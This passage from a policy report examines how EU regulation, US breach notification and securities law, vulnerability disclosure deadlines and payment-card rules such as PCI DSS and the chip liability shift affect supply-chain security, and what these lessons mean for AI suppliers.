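The EU also regulates customers, who can pass security requirements on to their suppliers through contracts. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, transport and cloud computing. They must manage the security of their direct suppliers, taking into account each supplier's weaknesses and how securely it develops software. Organisations classed as essential risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and their senior managers must approve and oversee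 the security measures. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

The word "direct" limits what these checks can achieve. Before the March 2026 attack, a client of Mercor would have learned about LiteLLM only by asking about Mercor's own components. A careful client can write such questions into its contracts, but the answers become less reliable with each step down the supply chain.

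Banks and other financial companies have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For important services, the contracts must give them the right to inspect the supplier and a workable way to leave.

DORA also lets European financial supervisors examine the most critical suppliers themselves. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. With this oversight, banks don't each have to pay for their own inspection of the same supplier when the improvements also help their competitors. It also gives supervisors access that a small bank could never negotiate.

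The supervisors' powers are strongest when they need information. A critical supplier that refuses to provide it can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily turnover for up to six months, a maximum of about 0.5% of annual turnover. The supervisors' security recommendations are not binding, but they can publicise a supplier's refusal to follow them, and national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. The large cloud companies on the list of critical suppliers also host AI models. An AI developer that sells directly to banks could be added if enough banks came to depend on it.

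The AI Act adds duties specific to AI, and their dates have changed. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have extra duties. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists evaluating the models and reducing their risks among these. The developers must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Developers who breach the duties for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for the most serious violations of the Act.

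The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to protect them against attacks such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other safety laws. A high-risk system that also falls under the CRA meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the CRA's essential requirements.

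The same postponement delays the AI Act's main rule on supplier agreements. Once the rule applies, the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its AI components must have a written agreement that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. This could give the provider a contractual right to ask which datasets and models those components are built on. Organisations that use AI systems may need similar information when something goes wrong. Sharma argues in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that a supplier's public statement cannot establish how an incident affected a customer's own system.

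The written-agreement rule exempts free tools and components under an open-source licence, so the maintainers of a library like LiteLLM would not have to sign anything. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even when their developers give them away. A start-up that downloads such a model to build a recruitment tool would therefore need an agreement with the model's developer, which may not know the start-up exists and earns nothing from signing.

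## Laws that force breaches and vulnerabilities into the open

Reports under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act go to authorities, who usually keep them confidential. American law relies more on publicity. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell customers about a data breach, and by 2018 every other state had followed. Since December 2023, companies publicly traded in the US have also had to tell investors about serious incidents. Security researchers put similar pressure on software vendors by publishing flaws after a deadline.

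Publicity might lead managers to spend more on security for fear that customers will leave, investors will sell their shares or victims will sue. For the supplier with 200 customers, the control costs 0.3 million a year and lowers the risk of a compromise by one percentage point, so it is worth buying only if a compromise would cost the supplier at least 30 million. The direct cost is 1 million, so losses from publicity would have to reach 29 million.

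A breach notice also lets customers protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card. A notification law can therefore reduce harm without making any company more secure.

### What the state laws changed

The states adopted their laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates the method with two states. Between 2006 and 2007, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 to 89 per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a law, and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico, which had none. If reports in Colorado would otherwise have risen by the same 4.5, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people.

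Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison across all 50 states from 2002 to 2009, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated 5.7%, with a 95% range from 1.7% to 9.8%. They had two observations per state per year and controlled for income, unemployment, population, other kinds of fraud and related laws.

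They describe the result as a fall in identity theft from breaches, but their data covered identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets. If breaches cause 35% of cases, the highest share they cite, and the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1% fall in the total means about 17% fewer cases from breaches.

States did not adopt the laws at random, but Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that those with more identity theft acted sooner. The fall in identity theft was clearest about a year after adoption and was no longer distinguishable from zero at 18 months. Stricter laws had no greater effect than weaker ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of companies' precautions from that of consumers' precautions, although consumers seem to have done little. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit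 monitoring available to them.

Studies that cover more years have reached conflicting results. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found an early fall in identity theft, from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change overall from 2005 to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that companies suffered significantly fewer breaches once the laws applied to them. Those companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls.

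Breach counts are a poor measure of these laws' effect on security because the laws also change how many breaches companies report. Suppose 100 breaches happen in a year and companies reveal half of them. A law then cuts the number of breaches to 70 but makes companies reveal 90% of them. The recorded number rises from 50 to 63 even though breaches have fallen by 30%. A study that finds no change in recorded breaches may therefore miss a real improvement.

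Kesari suggests that the details of a law matter more than whether a state has one. He compared each state with a weighted average of other states whose identity theft rates had previously followed the same trend.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| The company must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| The company must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The law sets a deadline for notice | −9.3% |
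| The law covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| Victims may sue | −3.4% |
| The company must give notice even if it judges the risk of harm to be low | +4.9% |

The last estimate is surprising. One possible explanation is that customers who receive many harmless warnings start to ignore them all, though the data cannot confirm this. A regulator is better able than most customers to act on a notice. The estimates should not be added together, because a state may adopt several provisions at once.

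*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured how up to date companies kept their web server software, a sensible test of security because companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. Websites often reveal which version they run, and the Internet Archive had stored these details for 213,810 companies. After California's disclosure law, companies based there ran software about 2% newer than they otherwise would have, a difference of roughly ten days.

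The true effect may be larger, because the law protected Californian customers wherever the company was based. An Oregon retailer with customers in California had to obey it too, but the study counts that retailer as unaffected. Even so, ten days is a small response to a law that many lawyers at the time considered a serious threat.

Murciano-Goroff also describes a study by Miller and Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. The exemption gave hospitals a reason to encrypt in addition to the fear of publicity. However, encryption limits the damage from a breach and does little to keep attackers out.

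### Home Depot's customers

In September 2014, the American retailer Home Depot learned that thieves had stolen 56 million card numbers. The breach provided a good test of the theory that customers punish careless companies. For *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) obtained a large bank's records of debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores. They reasoned that customers could leave more easily if they lived near a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, so they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks around the disclosure.

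The stores near a Lowe's lost no measurable business relative to the others. Hydari and colleagues conclude that breach disclosure laws may be ineffective, which is a broader claim than their data support. Their estimate of the change in sales is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that was equal across both groups of stores.

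Many customers probably had little reason to leave Home Depot. Banks usually reimburse fraudulent card payments, and shoppers can't tell whether Lowe's protects card numbers any better. The attackers had entered Home Depot's network with a login stolen from one of its vendors, so any shoppers who left would have punished Home Depot rather than the vendor.

### How investors react

An event study estimates how much news moved a company's share price beyond what the market's movement would explain. Suppose a company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. In the three days around a breach announcement, the market rises 1% and the shares fall 0.3%. The shares would normally have risen 1.2%, so the "abnormal return" is −1.5%. If the company is worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $150 million in market value.

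One such result proves little, because shares that typically drift 2% a day from their expected path will typically drift about 3.5% over three days without any news. Averaging across 165 independent breaches reduces this noise to a standard error of about 0.27%.

In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied attacks in which outsiders stole personal information from American companies. Their summary slides report share-price reactions to 165 attacks between 2005 and 2017. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.84%. It was −1.09% for the 118 attacks that exposed financial information such as card numbers, and −0.23% for the other 47, a figure too small to distinguish from zero.

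Across 75 attacks, the companies lost about $104 billion in market value, while the known direct costs of investigations, repairs and legal penalties came to roughly $1 billion. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it includes only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, some of those falls would have happened anyway, and cost figures were available for only 21 of the 75 attacks. For those 21, direct costs were still well under a tenth of the lost value.

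Some of the remaining loss probably reflects expected damage to sales, but investors may also be learning that the risk of attack is higher than they thought. Kamiya and colleagues found that the breached companies' competitors lost 0.37% on average over the same three days. If investors had mainly expected customers to switch, competitors should have gained. One company's carelessness can therefore reduce its competitors' value, which is itself an externality.

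A later study casts doubt on whether cyber incidents in general move share prices. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined news reports from 2012 to 2022 and found an average loss of 0.89%, close to the earlier estimate. But the loss was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the fact that share prices become more volatile around an incident and that the returns of affected companies tend to move together.

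The second problem can easily change a conclusion. In the example with 165 events, a correlation of just 0.02 between each pair of returns doubles the standard error, from 0.27% to about 0.56%. An average loss of 0.84% is then only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily happen by chance. In Maréchal and colleagues' results, data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, as did incidents at healthcare companies, with an average loss of 5.2%. Ransomware had no detectable effect.

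The supplier with 200 customers would have to be worth about 2.3 billion for a 1.3% fall in market value to cost it the necessary 30 million. Investors therefore give a large software company some reason to protect its customers, but a small supplier very little, even when a compromise would do the same harm.

Researchers also disagree about how long the losses last. Maréchal and colleagues cite one study in which shares fell significantly only on the day after the announcement, and another in which breached companies' shares had underperformed by 3.5% after a year. Long periods are harder to study because shares that move by 2% a day can move by about 32% over a year for reasons unrelated to the breach.

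Credit ratings offer some evidence of lasting damage. Kamiya and colleagues found that two years after an attack, companies that lost financial information were rated about three quarters of a notch lower than similar companies that had not been attacked. The breached companies' boards were also 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk explicitly, and bonuses made up a smaller share of their chief executives' pay. These changes in management do not establish that the companies' systems became safer.

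Individual cases are a poor guide to how breaches affect profits. The retailer Target's earnings before interest and taxes fell by nearly 30% after its 2013 breach, according to NBER's *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks*, but Target was also losing a lot of money on its new stores in Canada. TJX, which owns T.J. Maxx, reported $178 million in costs from a breach it disclosed in 2007, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

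When a supplier is breached, its customers may suffer too. The best evidence for this comes from profits rather than share prices. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva found in 2023 that customers of the infected companies also lost profits, which made the total loss about four times the direct loss. Some customers later changed suppliers. But NotPetya stopped deliveries, which customers notice immediately, whereas a theft of data at a supplier might have no visible effect on them for months.

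### Breaches that companies conceal

Mandatory disclosure gives companies a reason to hide breaches or avoid looking for them. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and concealed the theft for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an FTC investigation.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders had exposed. In the month the news came out, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. The fall may have been larger for withheld attacks because companies hid the more serious ones, or because investors punished the concealment itself.

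If concealment explained the whole difference, hiding an attack would make financial sense whenever the chance of exposure was below about 19%. Nobody can calculate the real chance, because no dataset includes the attacks that stayed secret. Event studies also miss these attacks, so if companies successfully hide their worst breaches, the published averages understate how much investors would react to full disclosure.

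### The securities regulator's rule and its case against SolarWinds

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material". An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide this without unreasonable delay. The report must describe the incident and its likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. The Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety.

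The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a company may have to report a breach at its cloud provider. In its annual report, a company must also say whether it has a process for managing risks from its suppliers.

Materiality is a weak test for supply-chain harm because it depends on what matters to the company's own investors. If a compromise costs a large supplier 1 million and its customers 100 million, the supplier may judge the incident immaterial unless it expects lawsuits or lost sales. The customers, who need the information most, might then learn of it only if their contracts or another law requires notice.

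The SEC's most important test of what companies must say about their security was its case against SolarWinds. Russian hackers had used the company's software to get their code into government agencies in 2020. SolarWinds' shares fell about 25% in the two days after it disclosed the attack, far more than the average drop in any of the event studies. Shareholders sued, and the company settled for $26 million.

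The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that the company had praised its passwords and access controls on its website while employees were discussing serious weaknesses in both. The SEC also argued that a company with poor cybersecurity could be breaking a law on "internal accounting controls".

In July 2024 a federal judge rejected the argument about accounting controls and dismissed the claims about what SolarWinds had said after discovering the attack. The judge let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing, and no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

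The surviving claim could have given the SEC a way to enforce honesty about security, as the False Claims Act does for federal contractors. The 2024 ruling still suggests that a company risks misleading investors if it makes specific false statements to customers on its website, which may lead some companies to say less there.

The SEC had more success with some of SolarWinds' customers. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay between $990,000 and $4 million each over claims that they had played down intrusions linked to the same attack. According to the SEC, Unisys had described such attacks as a hypothetical risk even though it knew intruders had already taken data.

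### Deadlines for fixing flaws

The evidence for publicizing software flaws is more encouraging. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made its vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, its chance of releasing one within 30 days would rise from 26% to 53%.

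Vendors also repaired severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports, had not disclosed. Selection may explain part of this result, because flaws that become public early may affect more prominent products, whose vendors would have acted quickly anyway.

Investors also put some pressure on software vendors. In an event study cited by Romanosky and colleagues, Telang and Wattal (2007) found that a vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone announced a flaw in its product. The loss was greater when no patch was available, which gives vendors a reason to have one ready before the announcement.

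But a published flaw also helps attackers until users install a fix. Most researchers therefore tell the vendor privately first and threaten to publish after a deadline. These deadlines vary widely, as do those for disclosing breaches.

| Rule or policy | Who is told | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Affected residents and, in some states, a regulator | Often 45, 60 or 90 days; many states set no number |
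| SEC rule | The public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities, usually in confidence | 24 hours for the early warning |
| CERT Coordination Center | The public | 45 days after contacting the vendor |
| Google's Project Zero | The public | 90 days, or 7 if attackers already use the flaw |
| Zero Day Initiative | The public | 120 days |

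Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Still, a deadline of this kind avoids several weaknesses of breach laws. The vendor cannot hide the problem because an outsider has already found it, and it can avoid bad publicity by repairing the flaw promptly, which is what its customers need.

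### What carries over to AI

Vulnerability deadlines should work for much of the AI supply chain, because the programs that load, run and connect models are ordinary software. Models themselves are harder to repair. If researchers find a hidden trigger in a model's weights, the developer may have to retrain it, which may take more than 90 days. People who have already downloaded the model will keep using the flawed version unless they hear about the problem and replace it. Deadlines also create urgent work for volunteer maintainers without giving them any help to do it.

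State breach laws have less reach because they apply only when someone obtains personal information, such as a name together with a driving licence number. An attacker who poisons a model, steals its weights or takes a company's access keys may not obtain any. The malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March 2026 were built to steal credentials. Most of these laws would not have required notice if only credentials were stolen, but might have if customer records were stolen later.

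Investors can do little about suppliers without publicly traded shares, such as open-source projects and many AI start-ups. Private investors may react to a breach, but event studies cannot measure their reaction, and the SEC's rule does not normally apply to the companies they own. SolarWinds left the stock market in 2025, when a private-equity firm bought it for $4.4 billion.

Customers may put more pressure on AI suppliers to improve security than shoppers put on Home Depot. Those shoppers had little at stake and couldn't compare retailers' security. Meta had secrets to protect and enough expertise to investigate, and it paused its work with the data supplier Mercor within days of learning about the LiteLLM attack. A law that gave business customers prompt notice of a supplier's compromise would inform people who can act on it. Kesari's results for regulators and credit agencies support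 this, though they concern identity theft and may not hold for AI.

A more basic problem is that compromises are hard to detect. Card theft eventually shows up as fraudulent payments, but a tampered model can behave normally until an input triggers it. If only one compromise in five were discovered, the supplier with 200 customers would need to face a penalty of about 150 million for each discovery, instead of 30 million. The supplier would also have a reason not to inspect its models, since it cannot be required to disclose what it never finds. Disclosure rules for AI would therefore need a separate duty to test models and keep records of changes to them.

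## Payment cards: private security rules and shifted liability

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have imposed security rules on banks, shops and technology companies without waiting for legislation. Few shops can afford to stop taking cards, so they accept the networks' terms. Since 2004 the networks have required everyone who handles card data to follow a common security standard. In 2015 they changed who pays for counterfeit-card fraud in the United States. The effects of that change are unusually easy to study because each fraudulent payment leaves a record of the amount, the card and the shop.

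### How the contracts reach a whole supply chain

A card payment usually involves two banks. The issuer gives the customer the card, and the acquirer handles the shop's side of the payment. Visa and Mastercard bind both banks by contract. Their rules make the acquirer responsible for the shops it signs up, so it writes the security duties in those rules into its contracts with those shops. The shops must get written commitments from suppliers that handle card data for them.

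The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out these duties under 12 headings, such as encrypting card data sent over public networks and testing systems regularly. Large merchants typically need a yearly assessment by an approved assessor, while most small ones assess themselves using a questionnaire.

Penalties pass along the same contracts, with the network charging the acquirer and the acquirer recovering the money from the shop. After a breach at the shoe retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's banks, which then took it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back. The threat of a penalty is much more credible when the retailer has to sue to recover its money than when the victim has to sue to get paid, as in ordinary liability law.

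### How many organisations stay compliant

The best-known figures on compliance come from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024). They describe interim checks made some months before the yearly assessment, and nearly all the organisations checked had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon sells consulting to companies that have to comply, so it gains if they think compliance is difficult.

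| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Full compliance fell by about three quarters between 2016 and 2023, yet the average organisation was missing fewer controls at the end than at the start. Both can happen because a single lapse is enough to fail. If a company has 250 controls and each has a 99% chance of working on the day of the check, its chance of a perfect score is only 8%. The 14.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other organisations were neglecting security. More worryingly, only 47.6% met all the requirements for regular testing, which is how a company discovers that its other controls have lapsed.

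The samples also seem to be small. Verizon's percentages are consistent with 11 of 34 organisations meeting every requirement in 2022 and 9 of 63 in 2023. Even if the 2023 sample were random, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 25%. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted companies that year. Digital Transactions reports that 80% of organisations failed the interim check in an earlier Verizon survey, so compliance has risen and fallen over the past decade. According to that earlier survey, a pass proved compliance only "at that moment, for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked".

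### The Target breach

The retailer Target told Congress that it had obtained its PCI DSS certification in September 2013. Two months later attackers broke into its network and began to steal what became 40 million card numbers. Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, reconstructs the attack:

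1. The attackers sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that did not scan for threats in real time.
2. They stole Fazio's login to Target's network, which it used for billing and managing projects. Target rarely asked such contractors for a second login factor, according to a former manager there.
3. They moved from the edge of the network to the tills and installed software that copied card data during payment.
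4. Target's security systems raised several alerts, but its staff did not act on them.

PCI DSS required a second login factor for remote access to payment systems, but the attackers got in through the billing system, which technically was not one. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), citing a confidential document, reported that investigators Target hired after the breach found nothing inside the network that would have stopped an intruder from reaching every till in every store.

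Target was one of several companies that suffered a breach within a year of passing an assessment, according to Digital Transactions. Visa's head of risk, Ellen Richey, had defended the standard in 2009 by saying that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. This defence is weak. If most companies have at least one lapse on any given day, as Verizon's figures suggest, investigators will nearly always find one after a breach, whether or not it let the attackers in.

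Target bore most of the cost. It first recorded $17 million in costs after insurance, excluding the card networks' claims for counterfeit fraud (MPR News, *Data breach takes toll on Target profit*, 2014). In August 2014 it announced a further $148 million in costs, mostly for claims that included the networks', and expected insurers to reimburse $38 million (Kell, 2014). The total eventually reached about $292 million, of which insurance covered $90 million.

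Banks had to replace the stolen cards, which their trade associations estimated cost more than $200 million. Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards and about $39 million to other banks and credit unions, so the card issuers recovered perhaps half. A small refrigeration contractor could not have paid that much. Charging Target also made economic sense, since only Target could separate its billing system from its tills.

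### A new rule for counterfeit cards

A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto another card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes copying nearly useless. The chip protects a payment only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a chip reader. Before October 2015, American card-issuing banks generally paid for in-person fraud, so a shop that bought a chip reader mostly reduced the bank's losses.

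In 2011 and 2012 the networks announced a new rule, which took effect on 1 October 2015. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City explains how it divides the cost:

| Has the bank issued a chip card? | Does the shop accept chips? | Who pays for counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Bank |
| No | Yes | Bank |
| Yes | No | Shop |
| Yes | Yes | Bank, though there is little such fraud left |

A bank could now avoid the cost of fraud at shops without chip readers by issuing chip cards, and each new card gave those shops a reason to upgrade. A shop without a reader bore the whole loss, well above the 29% share at which the supplier with 200 customers would buy its control. Governments had pushed the change in many other countries, but Cooper and Zywicki point out in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that it came from private action in the United States.

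The networks collect the money through chargebacks. A cardholder reports a payment they did not make. If the network's rules put the loss on the shop, the cardholder's bank reverses the payment, and the shop's processor takes the money from the shop's account. The shop can then dispute the decision.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared the year after the new rule with an earlier year. For in-person payments without a PIN, the share of sales that shops lost to fraud rose sixfold. Shops lost more than $9 per $10,000 on swiped payments but about 2 cents per $10,000 on chip payments. At these rates, a shop with $1 million a year in such sales would save about $900 a year by switching from swiping to chips, so a $500 chip reader would pay for itself in under seven months. A shop with $50,000 a year in sales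 would save about $45 a year and need about 11 years to recover the reader's cost.

The rule also left many small and medium-sized shops liable even though they had bought chip readers, because new readers needed certification before they could process chip payments and certification was delayed. Visa later stopped banks from charging back counterfeit payments under $25 and limited the number of chargebacks per account.

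### Adoption, fraud and what the rule explains

Chip readers spread quickly in American shops. The number of locations that accepted chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million, or 80% of storefronts, in June 2019 (Visa, 2019). The share had been 44% in March 2017 (Visa, 2017). By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person payments with credit cards and ordinary debit cards used both a chip card and a chip reader.

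The Federal Reserve (2018) surveyed the networks about the first full year:

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person payments using a chip, by value | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Fraud with counterfeit cards | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Remote card fraud, such as online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

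Visa reported larger falls by early 2019, with counterfeit fraud down 87% at shops that had fully upgraded and 62% across all shops. The 87% figure overstates the benefit because it excludes any fraud that thieves moved to shops without chip readers.

Data on debit cards are less encouraging. The Kansas City Fed estimates that counterfeit fraud on the group of networks that includes Visa and Mastercard fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person debit payments in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. It fell from $3.20 in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021 on networks that traditionally require a PIN. Visa's figures cover credit cards too and stop two years earlier, which may explain some of the difference. U.S. chip cards also kept their magnetic stripes, so a thief can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the reader may then accept the stripe instead.

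A chip alone also does not stop someone from using a stolen card. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that in 2015, the fraud rate for in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN was less than a third of the rate for in-person payments without one. But American networks did not generally require PINs, and Visa's liability rule did not cover lost and stolen cards. On the group of networks that includes Visa and Mastercard, the rate of debit fraud with lost and stolen cards nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021.

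In 2016, remote fraud rose by $1.2 billion while in-person fraud fell by $0.8 billion, which may mean that thieves moved online. Some of the rise came from growth in online shopping, but the remote fraud rate, calculated from figures gathered by Gerdes and colleagues, also rose, from about $15 to $19 per $10,000.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip*, found no such jump for debit cards. On the networks that include Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose by $2.60 per $10,000 in the two years before the new rule and by less than $2 in the two years after it. Remote fraud had surged in other countries after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American thieves had less reason to switch to remote fraud, since in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American companies already had better defences against online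 fraud.

There is some evidence that thieves moved to weaker offline targets. The card networks gave petrol stations about five more years to upgrade, and fraud chargebacks at the stations rose in the first year of the new rule, even though it did not yet apply to them.

The evidence that the rule moved losses onto shops is strong, because shops' losses multiplied while the total rate of in-person fraud did not rise. Given its timing, the rule probably also caused much of the rush to install chip readers, although the Target and Home Depot breaches gave retailers another reason to act. Its effect on total fraud is much less certain, because there is no group of similar American shops and banks outside the rule to compare against. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports that debit fraud of all kinds at large banks rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011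 to $17.60 in 2023, but it might have risen further without chips.

Issuing banks' share of debit card fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, largely because merchants usually pay for online fraud. Cardholders' share rose from under 2% to 21.8%. Hayashi found no change in consumer-protection rules up to 2021 that would explain the early part of this increase. If banks are refusing more cardholder claims, they have less reason to prevent fraud, as Anderson described in the case of British cash machines.

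### State laws that use recognised standards

Some states have strengthened these private rules with laws. Minnesota passed a law in 2007 that bans businesses from keeping certain card data, such as the full contents of the magnetic stripe, after a bank has approved a payment. A business that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must repay the banks' reasonable costs. Banks sued Target under the law, and a federal judge let their claim proceed in 2014, but Target settled before trial.

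Since 2010, Nevada has required businesses that accept cards to follow PCI DSS. A compliant business is not liable for damages from a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Under a 2010 Washington State law, large merchants that fail to protect card data must repay banks the cost of replacing cards, unless they passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year. Target had been certified about two months before the attackers broke in, so a rule like this could have exempted it.

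To qualify for protection under Ohio's 2018 law, a company must have been maintaining and following a suitable security programme at the time of the breach, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. A certificate alone is not enough, and PCI DSS counts only alongside another recognised framework. Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) explains that businesses can also qualify by complying with certain federal laws, such as the health-privacy law HIPAA.

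The law firm ZwillGen warns that a company may struggle to prove it qualifies, since some frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification. The law requires "reasonable" conformity, and Verizon's figures suggest that few companies would qualify if it required perfect compliance. The defence also covers only tort claims, according to Wilson Elser's *States enact safe harbor laws that provide affirmative defenses*, so it would not protect a shop from penalties under its card contracts.

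No published study appears to have measured whether these laws improved security. Researchers could compare states, as Kesari did for breach notification, but the effect may be hard to detect. A company that sells nationwide can face lawsuits in many states, so a defence in one reduces its expected costs only slightly.

### Who could play the card network's role in AI

Cloud companies are the closest match to the card networks. They have a contract with each customer, bill it and can suspend its account. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already require a second login factor for many of their cloud accounts. But while shops can't easily refuse Visa, a cloud company that imposed much stricter terms might lose customers to a rival.

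Large laboratories that buy training data also have bargaining power. Meta could have made pinned dependencies a condition of its contract with Mercor and required Mercor to demand the same of its own suppliers. This would have covered Mercor's paid suppliers but not LiteLLM, whose library is free, so Mercor had no payment to withhold. Similarly, model hubs can refuse to host a file, but they don't pay most of the people who upload models, so they have no payments to take back from them after an attack.

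Losses from AI security failures are also hard to measure and trace. When a bank sees fraud on a thousand cards, it can look for a shop where customers used them all. Stolen training data leaves no comparable trail, since several suppliers may have held copies, and its value depends on what a competitor does with it. A hidden trigger in a model may never be found. The card networks could also simply check whether a shop accepted chip cards, but no single device does as much to secure a model.

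Stolen cloud accounts are an exception. After LiteLLM's second compromise, the attacker tested which AI models the stolen accounts could run, at the owners' expense. A cloud company knows the size of the bill and usually which credential the thief used. It could copy the 2015 rule by cancelling the bill for customers who used short-lived credentials and charging those who kept permanent ones. If it did not offer short-lived credentials, it would pay the bill itself. This would give both the company and its customers a reason to abandon permanent credentials, though it would cover only a small part of the harm that a compromised supplier can cause.

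A company with this much power might also write rules that favour its own business. Visa and Mastercard held rights to the chip technology and could have used them to shut smaller American debit networks out of chip payments. Federal rules already required every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, and after a long dispute the two companies agreed to share the necessary technology from 2014. The large cloud companies sell their own AI models, so they could similarly use security terms against competing models.

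## Cyber insurance and the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate

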